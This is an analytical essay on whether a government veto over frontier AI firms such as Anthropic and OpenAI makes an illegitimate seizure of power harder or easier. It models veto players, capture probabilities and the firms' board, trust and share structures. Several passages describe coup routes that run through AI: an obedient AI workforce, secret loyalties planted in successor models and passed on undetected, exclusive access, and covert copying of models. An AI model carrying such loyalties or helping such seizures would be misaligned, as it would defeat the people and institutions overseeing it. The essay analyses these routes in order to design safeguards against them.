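# Government vetoes over frontier AI firms: when an added veto player makes seizure of power harder and when it makes it easier

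## The question and the actors

The few companies that build the world's most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI firms. The chief executive decides most of what such a firm does with its systems. The people who can stop the chief executive mostly work or hold votes in the firm: the board, the shareholders, the staff, and sometimes a trust or foundation. Their powers to block decisions by the firm's leaders are its private checks. A government veto would add an outside check by giving a public body the legal power to stop the firm from training, deploying or transferring an AI system. Would that make it harder for one person or a small group to seize control of the AI or the country?

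Whether an added veto player makes seizing power harder depends on how its power combines with existing powers. A second lock on a door makes theft harder if the thief must open both, but a second door makes it easier because the thief can try either. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 10% chance of beating any one lock. If the locks are independent, putting two on one door lowers the thief's chance of getting in to 1%, while putting one on each of two doors raises it to 19%. Two locks that open with the same key leave it at 10%.

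A government veto over a frontier AI firm can make seizing power harder or easier. It makes it harder when a would-be seizer needs the consent of both the firm's board and a government agency. It makes it easier when an official who can hold back the firm's product uses that threat to gain control of the firm without dealing with the board.

### What counts as a seizure, and who might try one

An illegitimate seizure happens when a person or small group goes outside lawful and accountable procedures to take control of a frontier firm's AI or to use it to take political power. It is not a seizure in this sense when a board dismisses a chief executive under the firm's own rules, or when a legislature nationalises a firm by statute and lets the owners challenge the decision in court, whatever the policy's merits.

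A lawful act can still be part of a seizure of power, though. The research organisation Forethought points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state can remove checks one at a time while working inside the political system, and that some useful steps towards a coup, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to one person, may break no law. A seizure carried out with good motives also counts as a seizure. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of a government AI project sends robots to surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

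Forethought expects that an attempt to seize power would most likely come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. To judge a veto, it is enough to sort these actors into two groups. Insiders are the founders, executives and others who hold power within the firm. Incumbents are the officials, including generals, who hold government power at the time.

Both groups have always needed a great deal of help. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of them can balk. The core of Forethought's case is that AI better than the top human experts would do away with much of this dependence, and the organisation names three risk factors:

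- **Singular loyalty.** A leader could replace people with AI that openly obeys the leader alone. A president might press for military robots that put presidential orders first, and a chief executive might do the same with the AI that replaces the firm's engineers.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI could appear to serve an institution while it works for someone else. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce orders it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and in time the army buys equipment that they designed, having tested it and found nothing.
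- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy for themselves. An executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity, a head of state on grounds of national security.

The three reinforce one another, because someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers is also best placed to plant a loyalty that nobody else can find.

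The concern about secret loyalties in AI systems rests mostly on argument and scenarios. Researchers have built small demonstrations of AI that hides its aims, but Forethought thought in April 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed would still be very difficult, partly because it took so much technical work. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produced most of the code at the major AI companies. This makes Forethought's assessment less reassuring, because fewer people are in a position to notice something odd in the work when AI does more of it.

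A government veto adds someone who can block insiders from seizing power. It adds little or no protection against incumbents if they hold the veto themselves, and it may give them a power they lacked.

### The people who could stop it

Inside the firm, the chief executive gives the orders and usually has the widest access to the systems. Founders may hold shares with extra votes, which in some companies let them outvote all other shareholders. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Some firms have another body meant to consider more than profit. At Anthropic this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei describes as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. At other firms it may be a nonprofit foundation. Shareholders own the company and normally elect directors. The staff have few formal powers, but they have considerable influence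 for as long as the firm needs them, because they can refuse orders, resign or speak out.

Within government, an agency would usually hold the veto. It would test a model, or review someone else's tests, and then allow or forbid the release. In the United States, the president chooses the heads of most agencies and commands the armed forces. Courts can overturn an agency's or a president's orders, but only after someone sues, and the ruling may come late. The legislature funds the agency and writes the statute that creates the veto, and it can later change either one.

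Some of these actors are veto players, the political science term for people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A would-be seizer has to get past them or win them over. Capture means getting a veto player to serve the would-be seizer, through bribery, threats, appointments, loyalty or deception.

### Madison: the means and the motive to resist

Two traditions bear on the question. The older goes back to the defence of the draft US Constitution in 1788. In *Federalist 47*, James Madison called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether or not those who held the powers had been elected. He accepted that each branch could have some part in the others' acts, but saw danger when the same people held the whole power of more than one branch.

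Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would not keep the branches apart, and he gave two examples. Virginia's constitution declared its branches separate, but the executive and the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature habitually directed the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had repeatedly changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required it to leave fixed.

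The remedy in *The Federalist 51* is to give the people in each office "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. So the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. Madison thought the same policy ran through private as well as public affairs, and it applies easily to a firm. A director who owes the seat to the founder has the means to object but little motive, as does a regulator whom the president can fire at will.

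Madison also had doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature, though it looked like the natural defence of a weaker branch. The executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions, and on extraordinary ones it might be "perfidiously abused". Madison had a president and a Congress in mind, but both failures also apply to a regulator with a veto over a company. The agency may approve everything for years, and then someone may use its power for a purpose that nobody voted for.

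### Tsebelis: counting the people who must agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis made it possible to compare checks and balances across countries. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. Institutional veto players, such as the US president, the House and the Senate, get their power from the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. No constitution gives a small coalition party a veto, but the party can leave if its partners ignore it, and the parties then have to negotiate over a government again.

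Firms have rough equivalents of both. A board's veto comes from the company's rules. A group of researchers whom the firm cannot do without also has a veto, but only for as long as their departure would hurt the firm.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, holds that large changes get harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more internally united. Counting veto players can mislead, because a new one whose position lies among those of the others doesn't make change any harder. Tsebelis takes no view on whether making change hard is good. Whether people want it will depend on whether they like the status quo.

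### What a theory of lawmaking leaves out

Tsebelis's veto player theory fits passing a law much better than stealing an AI, because it assumes that people obey the rules. A bill fails if the Senate votes no, but a seizer who lacks the board's agreement may not ask for it, and may instead copy the model or retrain it before the board finds out.

Tsebelis also takes preferences as given. In a footnote in *Veto Players*, he excludes cases in which someone receives a payoff for accepting what they would otherwise refuse. He grants that this happens, but argues that including it would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. The simplification is sensible for a study of legislatures, but it removes most of the subject from a study of seizure, because people who seize power get past vetoes by bribing, frightening and replacing those who might object.

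Tsebelis does not count the president of Germany's Weimar Republic as a veto player, because he treats the power to appoint or dismiss a government, or to declare a state of emergency, as irrelevant to an analysis of who can block decisions. Yet Hitler's seizure of power depended on those powers. President Paul von Hindenburg used them to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 and, four weeks later, to suspend civil liberties by emergency decree.

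An analysis of seizure therefore has to distinguish the power to block from the power to command, which a theory of lawmaking need not do. A player with the power to block can only stop an act, while one with the power to command can make an act happen without the others' agreement, and can appoint or remove other veto players. The distinction appears in a passage Tsebelis quotes from the Roman historian Livy about the tribunes of the common people, who had only the right to protest by veto while the other party held executive power, and who had become objects of contempt.

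More vetoes can lead to the seizure of power they are meant to prevent. Tsebelis expects that the military may replace a presidential system that cannot solve its problems because too many players block every change.

The part of the theory that still applies is the practice of asking whose agreement a given act needs. The answer can include actors with no official veto. Tsebelis notes that armies, courts and individuals in sensitive posts can all act as veto players, and says that anyone studying a particular case should identify every one that matters. In an AI firm, that might include the engineer who controls access to the model.

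### Checks on firms and checks on governments

Amodei thinks AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", so he argues for restraining both. He fears that a state could use automated weapons to carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and surveillance to work out each citizen's private thoughts from data already on sale. He also cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where firms grew strong enough to capture the state or to behave like one. He wants more separation of power inside AI firms than private companies usually have. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, but only over four named risks and with protections against political favouritism.

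Amodei runs a firm that this power would bind, so he has an interest in keeping its terms narrow. His call for checks on chief executives is still significant, because they would apply to him. Forethought, which sells no AI models, makes similar recommendations: strong independent boards, staff who keep their influence even once AI could replace them, and contracts that let the company and the government each veto especially dangerous projects.

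The opposing worry is that incumbents could use a state veto to increase their own power. An official who can hold up a release can also offer to approve it in exchange for a friend's seat on the board, early access to an unreleased model, or a government version with fewer limits on whose orders it follows. The official needs no legal right to any of these, because the firm grants them to get its product out. Forethought also provides much of the support for this worry. It warns that a head of state could enforce laws selectively against opponents, and that gathering AI development into a single project, which a government might do for security, could significantly raise the risk of a coup. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had himself cautioned that government action can coerce the unwilling and that regulation often worsens the problem it was meant to solve.

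Nobody in this debate thinks an unchecked firm is safe. They disagree about whether a veto would remain only a power to block once an ambitious official held it. The answer depends on who appoints the official, what the veto covers, and who can overrule it.

### The tests, in order

One can judge a particular arrangement in six steps.

1. List the routes. A route is one way of achieving a seizure, together with the set of actors whose agreement or submission it needs.
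2. For each route, find out who can block it and who can command it, inside the firm and in government.
3. Ask what another veto would protect. A veto preserves the status quo, and after a successful seizure the status quo belongs to the seizer.
4. Look for a single cause, such as one appointment or one threat, that could capture several veto holders together.
5. Draft the veto so that its holder cannot turn it into a command.
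6. Compare whole arrangements, with the veto and without it, over all the routes at once. A veto that narrows one route slightly and opens another wide is a bad bargain.

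## List the routes to seizure and who must agree on each

An analysis of a veto should first name the act the veto is meant to prevent, because "seizing the AI" is too vague. The phrase covers both a chief executive who gets a copy of the firm's strongest model that obeys nobody else and a president who gets sole command of that model. The chief executive may have to get past the board and the staff, while the president may only have to frighten the chief executive. A veto over model releases could therefore matter in one case and be useless in the other.

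For each act, the list should include every way to carry it out and the smallest set of people or bodies whose agreement or submission each way requires. A person or body belongs in that set only if the attempt would fail when they refuse and everyone else gives in. If either of two people would be enough, such as two engineers who can each copy the model, the list should show two routes with one name on each.

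The smallest group that can seize power can be much smaller than an organisation chart suggests. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. The rest of the army only had to stay in barracks, whether or not it agreed with the coup, which is why submission counts as well as agreement.

A short list for an imaginary firm might look like this:

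| Route | Whose agreement or submission it needs | What a government veto over training and release adds |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive openly takes sole control of the model | The board, the trust and the staff | One more body to capture |
| An official takes over the model under an emergency clause | The official | Nothing, and the law that creates the veto may also create the clause |
| The chief executive has an obedient AI hide a loyalty in the next model | Nobody who knows about it | Nothing |

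### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that the chief executive of this firm has a 0.2 chance of capturing the board, a 0.3 chance of capturing the trust and a 0.5 chance of capturing the staff. These figures are illustrative, as are all the probabilities that follow. Nobody has measured such things. If the open route needs all three, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture another, the chance of success is the product:

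0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

Even staff who would give way half the time cut the risk in half. If the chief executive replaces them with AI that obeys every order, the probability that the workforce gives way rises from 0.5 to 1 and the overall risk doubles to 6%, even though the board and the trust are as strong as before. This is why Forethought worries about an AI workforce with a singular loyalty. Multiplying the probabilities is not valid if a single threat or appointment can capture several of these bodies together.

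When any one of several routes would be enough, the chance of seizure is one minus the product of the routes' chances of failure. If someone has two separate routes, one with a 3% chance of success and the other with a 5% chance, the chance that both fail is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, so the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 8%.

Routes often share an actor, and then this formula overstates the risk. Suppose one route needs the board and the trust, and another needs the board and a government agency. If the seizer's chances of capturing them are 0.2 for the board, 0.3 for the trust and 0.2 for the agency, the two routes have chances of 6% and 4%, and the formula gives a combined risk of 9.8%. But both routes fail if the seizer can't capture the board. The correct risk is the chance of capturing the board, 0.2, times the chance of capturing at least one of the other two, 0.44, which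 is 8.8%. The gap is small here, but it grows when the shared actor is hard to capture and the others are easy. A strong board reduces the risk more when every route needs its agreement than when only one does.

### The break-even for a new veto

If a government agency also holds a veto over the open route, and the chief executive has a 20% chance of capturing that agency, the route's chance of success falls by four-fifths, from 3% to 0.6% (0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006).

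But laws seldom do only one thing. Suppose that the same law lets an official take over a model in an emergency. That is a power to command, and whoever captures it no longer needs the board, the trust or the staff. Call the chance of capturing it *c*. There are now two routes, and the law leaves the total risk where it was when

1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − *c*) = 0.03.

So 1 − *c* = 0.97 / 0.994 ≈ 0.976, which gives *c* ≈ 0.024. If the chance of capturing the power to command is above about 2.4%, a seizure is more likely with the law than without it.

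The same steps give a general rule. If *p* is the chance of a seizure before the law and *q* is the chance of capturing the new veto, the break-even is

*c* = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

The break-even falls from *p* (3% in the example) when nobody could capture the veto (*q* = 0) to zero when anybody could (*q* = 1). At zero, any new power to command is a loss with no offsetting benefit.

The law does good only if the seizer's chance of capturing the power to command is below 2.4%. The seizer in the example can capture the veto one time in five, so the command must be more than eight times as hard to capture as the veto that came with it. That's difficult to believe if the same official holds both, because anyone who captures the official can then use the command without the board's agreement, and the risk is 20%.

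The rule also means that the same law can help at one firm and do harm at another. At a firm where a dominant founder already has a 40% chance of a successful seizure, the break-even is about 35%, so even a rather dangerous emergency clause might be worth accepting to get the veto. The better a firm's private checks, the less a government veto adds and the smaller the risk that would cancel its benefit.

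The 2.4% break-even assumes that the seizer can try both routes and that attempts on each are equally likely. If a failed attempt puts everyone on guard, a sensible seizer tries only the easier route, and the break-even rises to 3%. The open route suits insiders, while the emergency clause suits officials, so if officials were twice as likely as insiders to try, the break-even would drop to roughly 1.2%. A new power might also tempt people who would never otherwise have thought of seizing an AI.

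### When two bodies must agree to stop something

So far, each added body has made seizure harder because it could stop the act by itself. But when two bodies must agree to stop the act, adding the second makes seizure easier, because the seizer needs to capture only one of them.

A legislature can make seizure easier without noticing. If it worries that an agency will abuse its veto, it might provide that a block takes effect only if a second body confirms it. This adds a check on the block, so a seizer can avoid being blocked by capturing either body. If each body independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the seizer's chance of getting past the veto rises from 20% with the agency alone to 36% with both bodies (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36).

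The outcome depends on which policy applies when the two disagree. *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances* (Forteza and Pereyra, 2017) models a president and a legislature under the rule that a reform passes only if both propose it. If they differ, the old policy stays, so either can preserve it alone. Similarly, if a law forbids the release of a model until two bodies approve, either body can block release. If the law instead allows release until both object, either can keep it legal by doing nothing.

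The rule that is worst at stopping a seizure is best at stopping abuse of the block itself. Someone who wants to hold up a firm's product for private ends needs both bodies if both must agree, but needs only one if either can block. A majority vote of three falls between them:

| Who can block | Chance that a seizer gets past the block | Chance that someone captures the power to block |
|---|---|---|
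| One body | 20% | 20% |
| Either of two bodies | 4% | 36% |
| Two bodies together | 36% | 4% |
| Any two of three bodies | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The figures again assume an illustrative 0.2 chance of capturing each body, independently of the others. The panel of three does better than a single body in both columns because the seizer and the abuser each have to capture two members. This advantage lasts only as long as the members are hard to capture together. If one person appoints all three, the panel is no harder to capture than a single body.

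### Greedy politicians who stop each other

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) formalizes the difference between needing everyone's agreement and needing anyone's. It treats a constitution as an incomplete contract that specifies who decides but not everything they may decide, so officials have room to use their power for their own benefit. Elections limit what officials take, which economists call rents, but don't eliminate it. The paper argues that separating the executive from the legislature helps only if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy needs the agreement of both.

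Forteza and Pereyra borrow this mechanism and model it in two steps. The executive first sets the total that politicians may take, from zero up to some maximum. The legislature then divides that total between the executive and itself. The executive expects the legislature to keep all of it and dislikes money going to its rival, so it sets the total at zero. Politicians therefore take nothing, even if both bodies are greedy. An executive with special powers would make both decisions and take the maximum.

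The result depends on the two bodies staying rivals. Suppose the maximum is 100 and the legislature can credibly promise to hand back half. Each would then get 50 instead of nothing, and both would accept as long as each cares more about its own takings than about the other's. In an earlier version of their paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson and colleagues therefore argued that appointment rules must be designed to prevent collusion. Madison wanted each branch to have little say in the other's appointments for much the same reason.

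According to the earlier version, separation can also hurt voters if it creates a common pool, a stock that each body can draw on without asking the other. Neither body then has much reason to hold back, because the other may take whatever it leaves. Voters also have to offer more to keep officials honest. If one official can empty a treasury of 100 but would lose office for doing so, voters have to make the office worth at least 100 to that official. If a second official can empty the same treasury, voters have to make two offices worth 100 each. There is some evidence for this from real governments. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Unified versus Divided Political Authority* (2017), cite work by Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen, who found that dividing authority among separately elected officials creates a common pool and leads to larger government.

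If a frontier firm may train a dangerous system only with a government agency's consent, and the agency cannot obtain the system by itself, each can block the other. If the firm's leaders can use the system as they like and officials can order their own access, either group can seize it without the other's agreement. In one respect, this is worse than giving two officials access to a treasury. Money that one official takes is no longer there for the next, but a model that one person copies is still on the firm's servers, so a second person could seize it too.

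The theory applies only in part. In it, politicians skim money and hope to keep their jobs, and they are restrained partly by the voters' power to dismiss them. Someone who succeeds in seizing power may never face an election again. The theory's requirement that two rivals agree on a single decision can still apply without voters.

### An objection to dividing power by function

Some scholars doubt that separating powers protects citizens. In *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*, Brennan and Hamlin (1994) observe that almost everyone supports the doctrine, but few agree on what it requires or how it is supposed to work. They use a simple model of voters, a legislature and an executive to show that dividing power by function can work systematically against voters. As liberals concerned with protecting citizens, they therefore argue for a general presumption against such divisions.

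Dividing control can backfire, as in the case of toll stations on a river. Suppose 100 boats would pass if the trip were free, and each extra coin of toll keeps one boat away. A single owner of the river earns most by charging 50 coins, and 50 boats pass. If two owners each control one station, each does best to charge about 33 coins. A boat then pays about 67 coins in all, and only about 33 boats pass. The boatmen are worse off, and the two owners together earn less than the single owner did, because each ignores how a higher toll reduces the other's trade.

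A public body that controls one step in building or releasing an AI could demand something from the firm in return for its approval. One agency might license models while another allocates computer chips, and each might make its own demands. The objection applies when a body has sole authority over some matter and can set its own terms for a decision. It has little force against a body that can only say yes or no, on grounds the law sets out beforehand, and that gains nothing from either answer. For seizure, the worst case is an official who demands command of the model in return for approval. The list then needs a new route on which only that official must agree, and the 2.4% break-even applies.

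The kind of division a law makes matters. Brennan and Hamlin later distinguished the separation of powers from the division of a single power, as in checks and balances. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita quote them as defining separation as "the pulling apart of distinct powers and allocating them to distinct agents", and class the theory of Persson and colleagues as one of checks and balances. The two results are therefore compatible, since Persson and colleagues show what two rivals can do when they share a decision, while Brennan and Hamlin show what can go wrong when each has its own function.

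There is still a case for separating powers by function. In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters can put one politician in charge of two tasks or elect a separate politician for each. A single politician works harder overall, and voters learn more about that person from seeing two results. With two politicians, voters can dismiss the bad one and keep the good one. When candidates differ greatly in ability, this flexibility outweighs the benefits of having a single politician. This might justify splitting an agency that both tests AI for safety and buys it for the army. But the model deals with effort and competence and leaves out officials who want to stay in office permanently, so it is weak evidence about seizure.

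### When a new check weakens the old ones

The calculations above assume that adding a government veto doesn't change the chances of capturing the board, the trust or the staff. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that checks make politicians cheaper to bribe by reducing what they can take for themselves. A rich elite has little to offer a president without checks, who already has the policy and money he wants, but a modest bribe can turn a president who gets little money from office because of checks. The argument is about countries with weak institutions, where such bribes are a serious possibility.

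Checks can also weaken one another without bribery. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe 2010) compares a president who acts alone, one who needs the consent of Congress, and one who may ask Congress or go ahead without it. In its model, voters reward and punish the president less sharply when there are checks inside the government, so adding a veto player need not change the likelihood of a policy change. Directors might likewise examine models less carefully if they know that an agency will examine every one.

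The other checks would have to weaken a lot to cancel the veto's benefit in the example, but not by an absurd amount. Suppose that after the veto arrives, the chance of capturing the board rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the trust from 0.3 to 0.6 and the staff from 0.5 to 0.75. With the agency at 0.2, the chance of capturing all four is 3.6%, compared with 3% for the original three without the veto. The overall risk rises even though no single check has collapsed, because the three increases multiply.

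Another route is for voters to remove a check altogether. Acemoglu and colleagues report that 72% of those voting in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009 approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. Their explanation is that checks make politicians cheaper to bribe, though they admit that the presidents' speeches never quite contain this idea. Forteza and Pereyra think this explanation fits these cases better than those of the 1990s, when popular presidents loosened checks to pass market reforms that the elites themselves wanted. They argue instead that voters give up a check when they believe it is blocking a reform the country needs.

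In their model, let *q* now stand for the voters' estimate of the chance that the reform is needed, and count the wrong policy as a loss of 1. If the checks stay, there is no reform, and the expected loss is *q*. If the checks go, the reform happens, and the expected loss is 1 − *q* plus *k*, the loss from whatever the president takes. Voters drop the checks when *q* is greater than (1 + *k*) / 2. If *k* is 0.4, they have to be more than 70% sure that the reform is needed. A president who can persuade voters of an emergency can therefore get past the legislature without the support of any legislator. A veto that often blocks AI systems the public wants could be removed in the same way.

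### Routes that pass through no decision

Vetoes work on decisions submitted for approval, but someone can seize power without submitting one, for example by secretly copying the model. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive with exclusive access to strong AI might use it to hack into robots that the army has already deployed. If a new model has a secret loyalty, the board and the agency both approve the model without knowing about the loyalty.

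If such a route has a 5% chance of success, it limits what any veto can achieve. With the open route at 3%, the total risk is about 7.9%. Adding the government veto lowers this to about 5.6%, a cut of less than a third, compared with four-fifths when the open route is the only one. The break-even stays at 2.4% because the hidden route multiplies both sides of the equation by the same factor, so a dangerous power to command is no safer even though a good veto is less valuable.

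If an inspection reveals a model's secret loyalty, the agency can veto the model's release. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties and security that protects against even a firm's senior executives. But auditors may have weaker AI than the firm, or too little access to the model's internals and training data to detect a secret loyalty.

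## Find out what boards, trusts, founders and staff can block

A government veto would come on top of the checks that a firm already has, so the next step is to find out what those checks can do. Legal names are a poor guide. A trust that chooses most of a board may have no say over any particular model, while one engineer may be able to hold up a release by refusing to start it. It helps to ask the same five questions about each body:

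- What can it stop?
- What can it order?
- Who appoints its members?
- Who can remove them?
- What does it get to know?

People tend to overlook whether those who could block a plan would find out about it, which can matter more than the other factors. Suppose a chief executive wants to make a secret copy of a model, and directors who found out would give way 20% of the time. If the directors have one chance in four of finding out, the plan gets past them 80% of the time: 75% because they never hear of it, and 5% because they hear of it and give way. Raising their chance of finding out to three in four cuts the figure to 40%. If they would never give way but still had one chance in four of finding out, the figure would fall only to 75%.

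Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. But a part-time director has to suspect something before asking, and management writes most of what the board reads. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### Anthropic's founders and shareholders

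A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, the S-1, describing who controls it. Anthropic filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and the sale closed on November 20, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The company now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
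| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the co-founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

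Class F is a single share. The co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however much new stock Anthropic issues, even if the founders give away almost all their other shares, so public investors can't outvote them.

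According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a majority of the founders who remain in the group decides how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, the votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. With all seven founders in place, Dario Amodei needs three of the other six to form a majority. He needs fewer as founders leave, and with three left, two people could direct more than half the votes in the company. The Class F share of the vote lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

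The founders' power is mostly the power to block. Under Delaware law, a merger or charter change normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the founders can stop either one but can't push it through against the board. They can, however, choose the directors for the three of seven board seats filled by the general vote.

Other shareholders have much less power to block decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Delaware lets holders of a large enough stake sue directors who neglect that balance, but a lawsuit would be slow, and the courts give informed and disinterested directors wide discretion.

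Some investors can also have influence as suppliers. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, and that neither stake carries a general vote. But Google also sells Anthropic computing capacity, and the contracts with suppliers govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. If a firm cannot train models without a supplier's chips, that supplier is an informal veto player. Zinner stresses that the contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Cash weakens this check. When Google and AMD bought shares alongside the public offering, $12.5 billion of financing that had depended on conditions became cash held by Anthropic.

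### What Anthropic's trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can generally remove them, but it cannot veto individual decisions, such as the release of a model. According to Anthropic's S-1, the trust's share carries no vote on matters put to shareholders generally. Popular AI notes that the filing also expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees act by choosing directors and giving advice.

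Earlier accounts made the trust sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from four days before the filing, described a trust that could block important decisions. The trust may be able to do this indirectly. Under the charter in force before the public offering, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then press the trust's directors to vote no, and replace any who refused. This process is slow, and it fails if the transfer happens first, because new directors can't recall a copied model.

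The trust also has only a one-seat majority on the board. A chief executive backed by the three directors elected by the general vote needs just one of the trust's four to win a vote. If each of the four had an illustrative 10% chance of siding with the chief executive, independently of the others, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. The trust could remove a director who changed sides, but only after it noticed the change.

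A vacant board seat can make seizing power even easier. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from early October 2026, described a board on which the trust had yet to fill a seat vacated in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Amodei. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so with the support of the two other directors not chosen by the trust, Amodei could have won a vote against all three who were. Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats now requires an additional approval, so whoever gives that approval may be able to deny the trust a majority.

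Someone trying to seize power might try to capture the trust, because the right to choose directors gives it power over what the firm does. Four of the trust's five places were filled when Anthropic issued its final prospectus, so three trustees made a majority. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. Three captured trustees could fill the vacancy with an ally, replace directors as far as the approval rule allowed, and have the new board dismiss the chief executive. An incumbent who wanted control of the firm might find this easier than dealing with its founders.

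The same appointment rule protects the trust from management. Anthropic said in an earlier announcement that the trustees chose new members in consultation with the company, but the prospectus requires only notice. Madison would have approved of this change, and of the trustees having no financial stake in the firm, which Anthropic presents as a deliberate safeguard.

It is less clear whether the trustees could recognise a dangerous model. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at spotting a chief executive who is gathering too much power, but they would need technical help to find a hidden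 loyalty in a model.

### Who can overrule the trust

Under the original design, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that 75% of the relevant voting power was enough until November 2025, and that majorities of the founders' and preferred shares provided another route, though its own check only partly confirmed the 75% figure. By September 2026, the charter contained no way for shareholders to overrule the trust. The post by loops infers that any such mechanism must have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

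Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders act through their Class F share, and the employees have Class E shares, which exist only for votes on a few such matters. Employees can therefore protect the trust by refusing to join the founders.

How well the employees can protect the trust depends on the majority required. If the founders needed two-thirds of the employees' votes, a little over a third of the employees could save the trust. If the founders needed only a bare majority, it would take half. Management can also change who votes through hiring, promotion and dismissal, and a firm that gives more of its work to AI may end up with few human employees who can vote.

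There is a good reason to let somebody overrule a trust. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, guardians like these can hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, and an override gives the firm a remedy if somebody captures them.

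But the override also lets the founders bypass an honest trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would make capturing three trustees much more valuable.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company's shares, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint every board member and replace any of them at any time. Anthropic's trust has a similar right over only four of seven board seats.

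The foundation has less power over the company than it appears to, because the two boards started out with nearly the same members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. People who sit on both boards have little reason to use the foundation to overrule the company. In Tsebelis's terms, the foundation's board is absorbed, meaning that it blocks nothing the company's board would have let through. Anyone who captured the company's board would also have captured most of the foundation's.

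Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. Conditions agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware reinforce this power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer, so the committee has some chance of learning about a problem before a launch.

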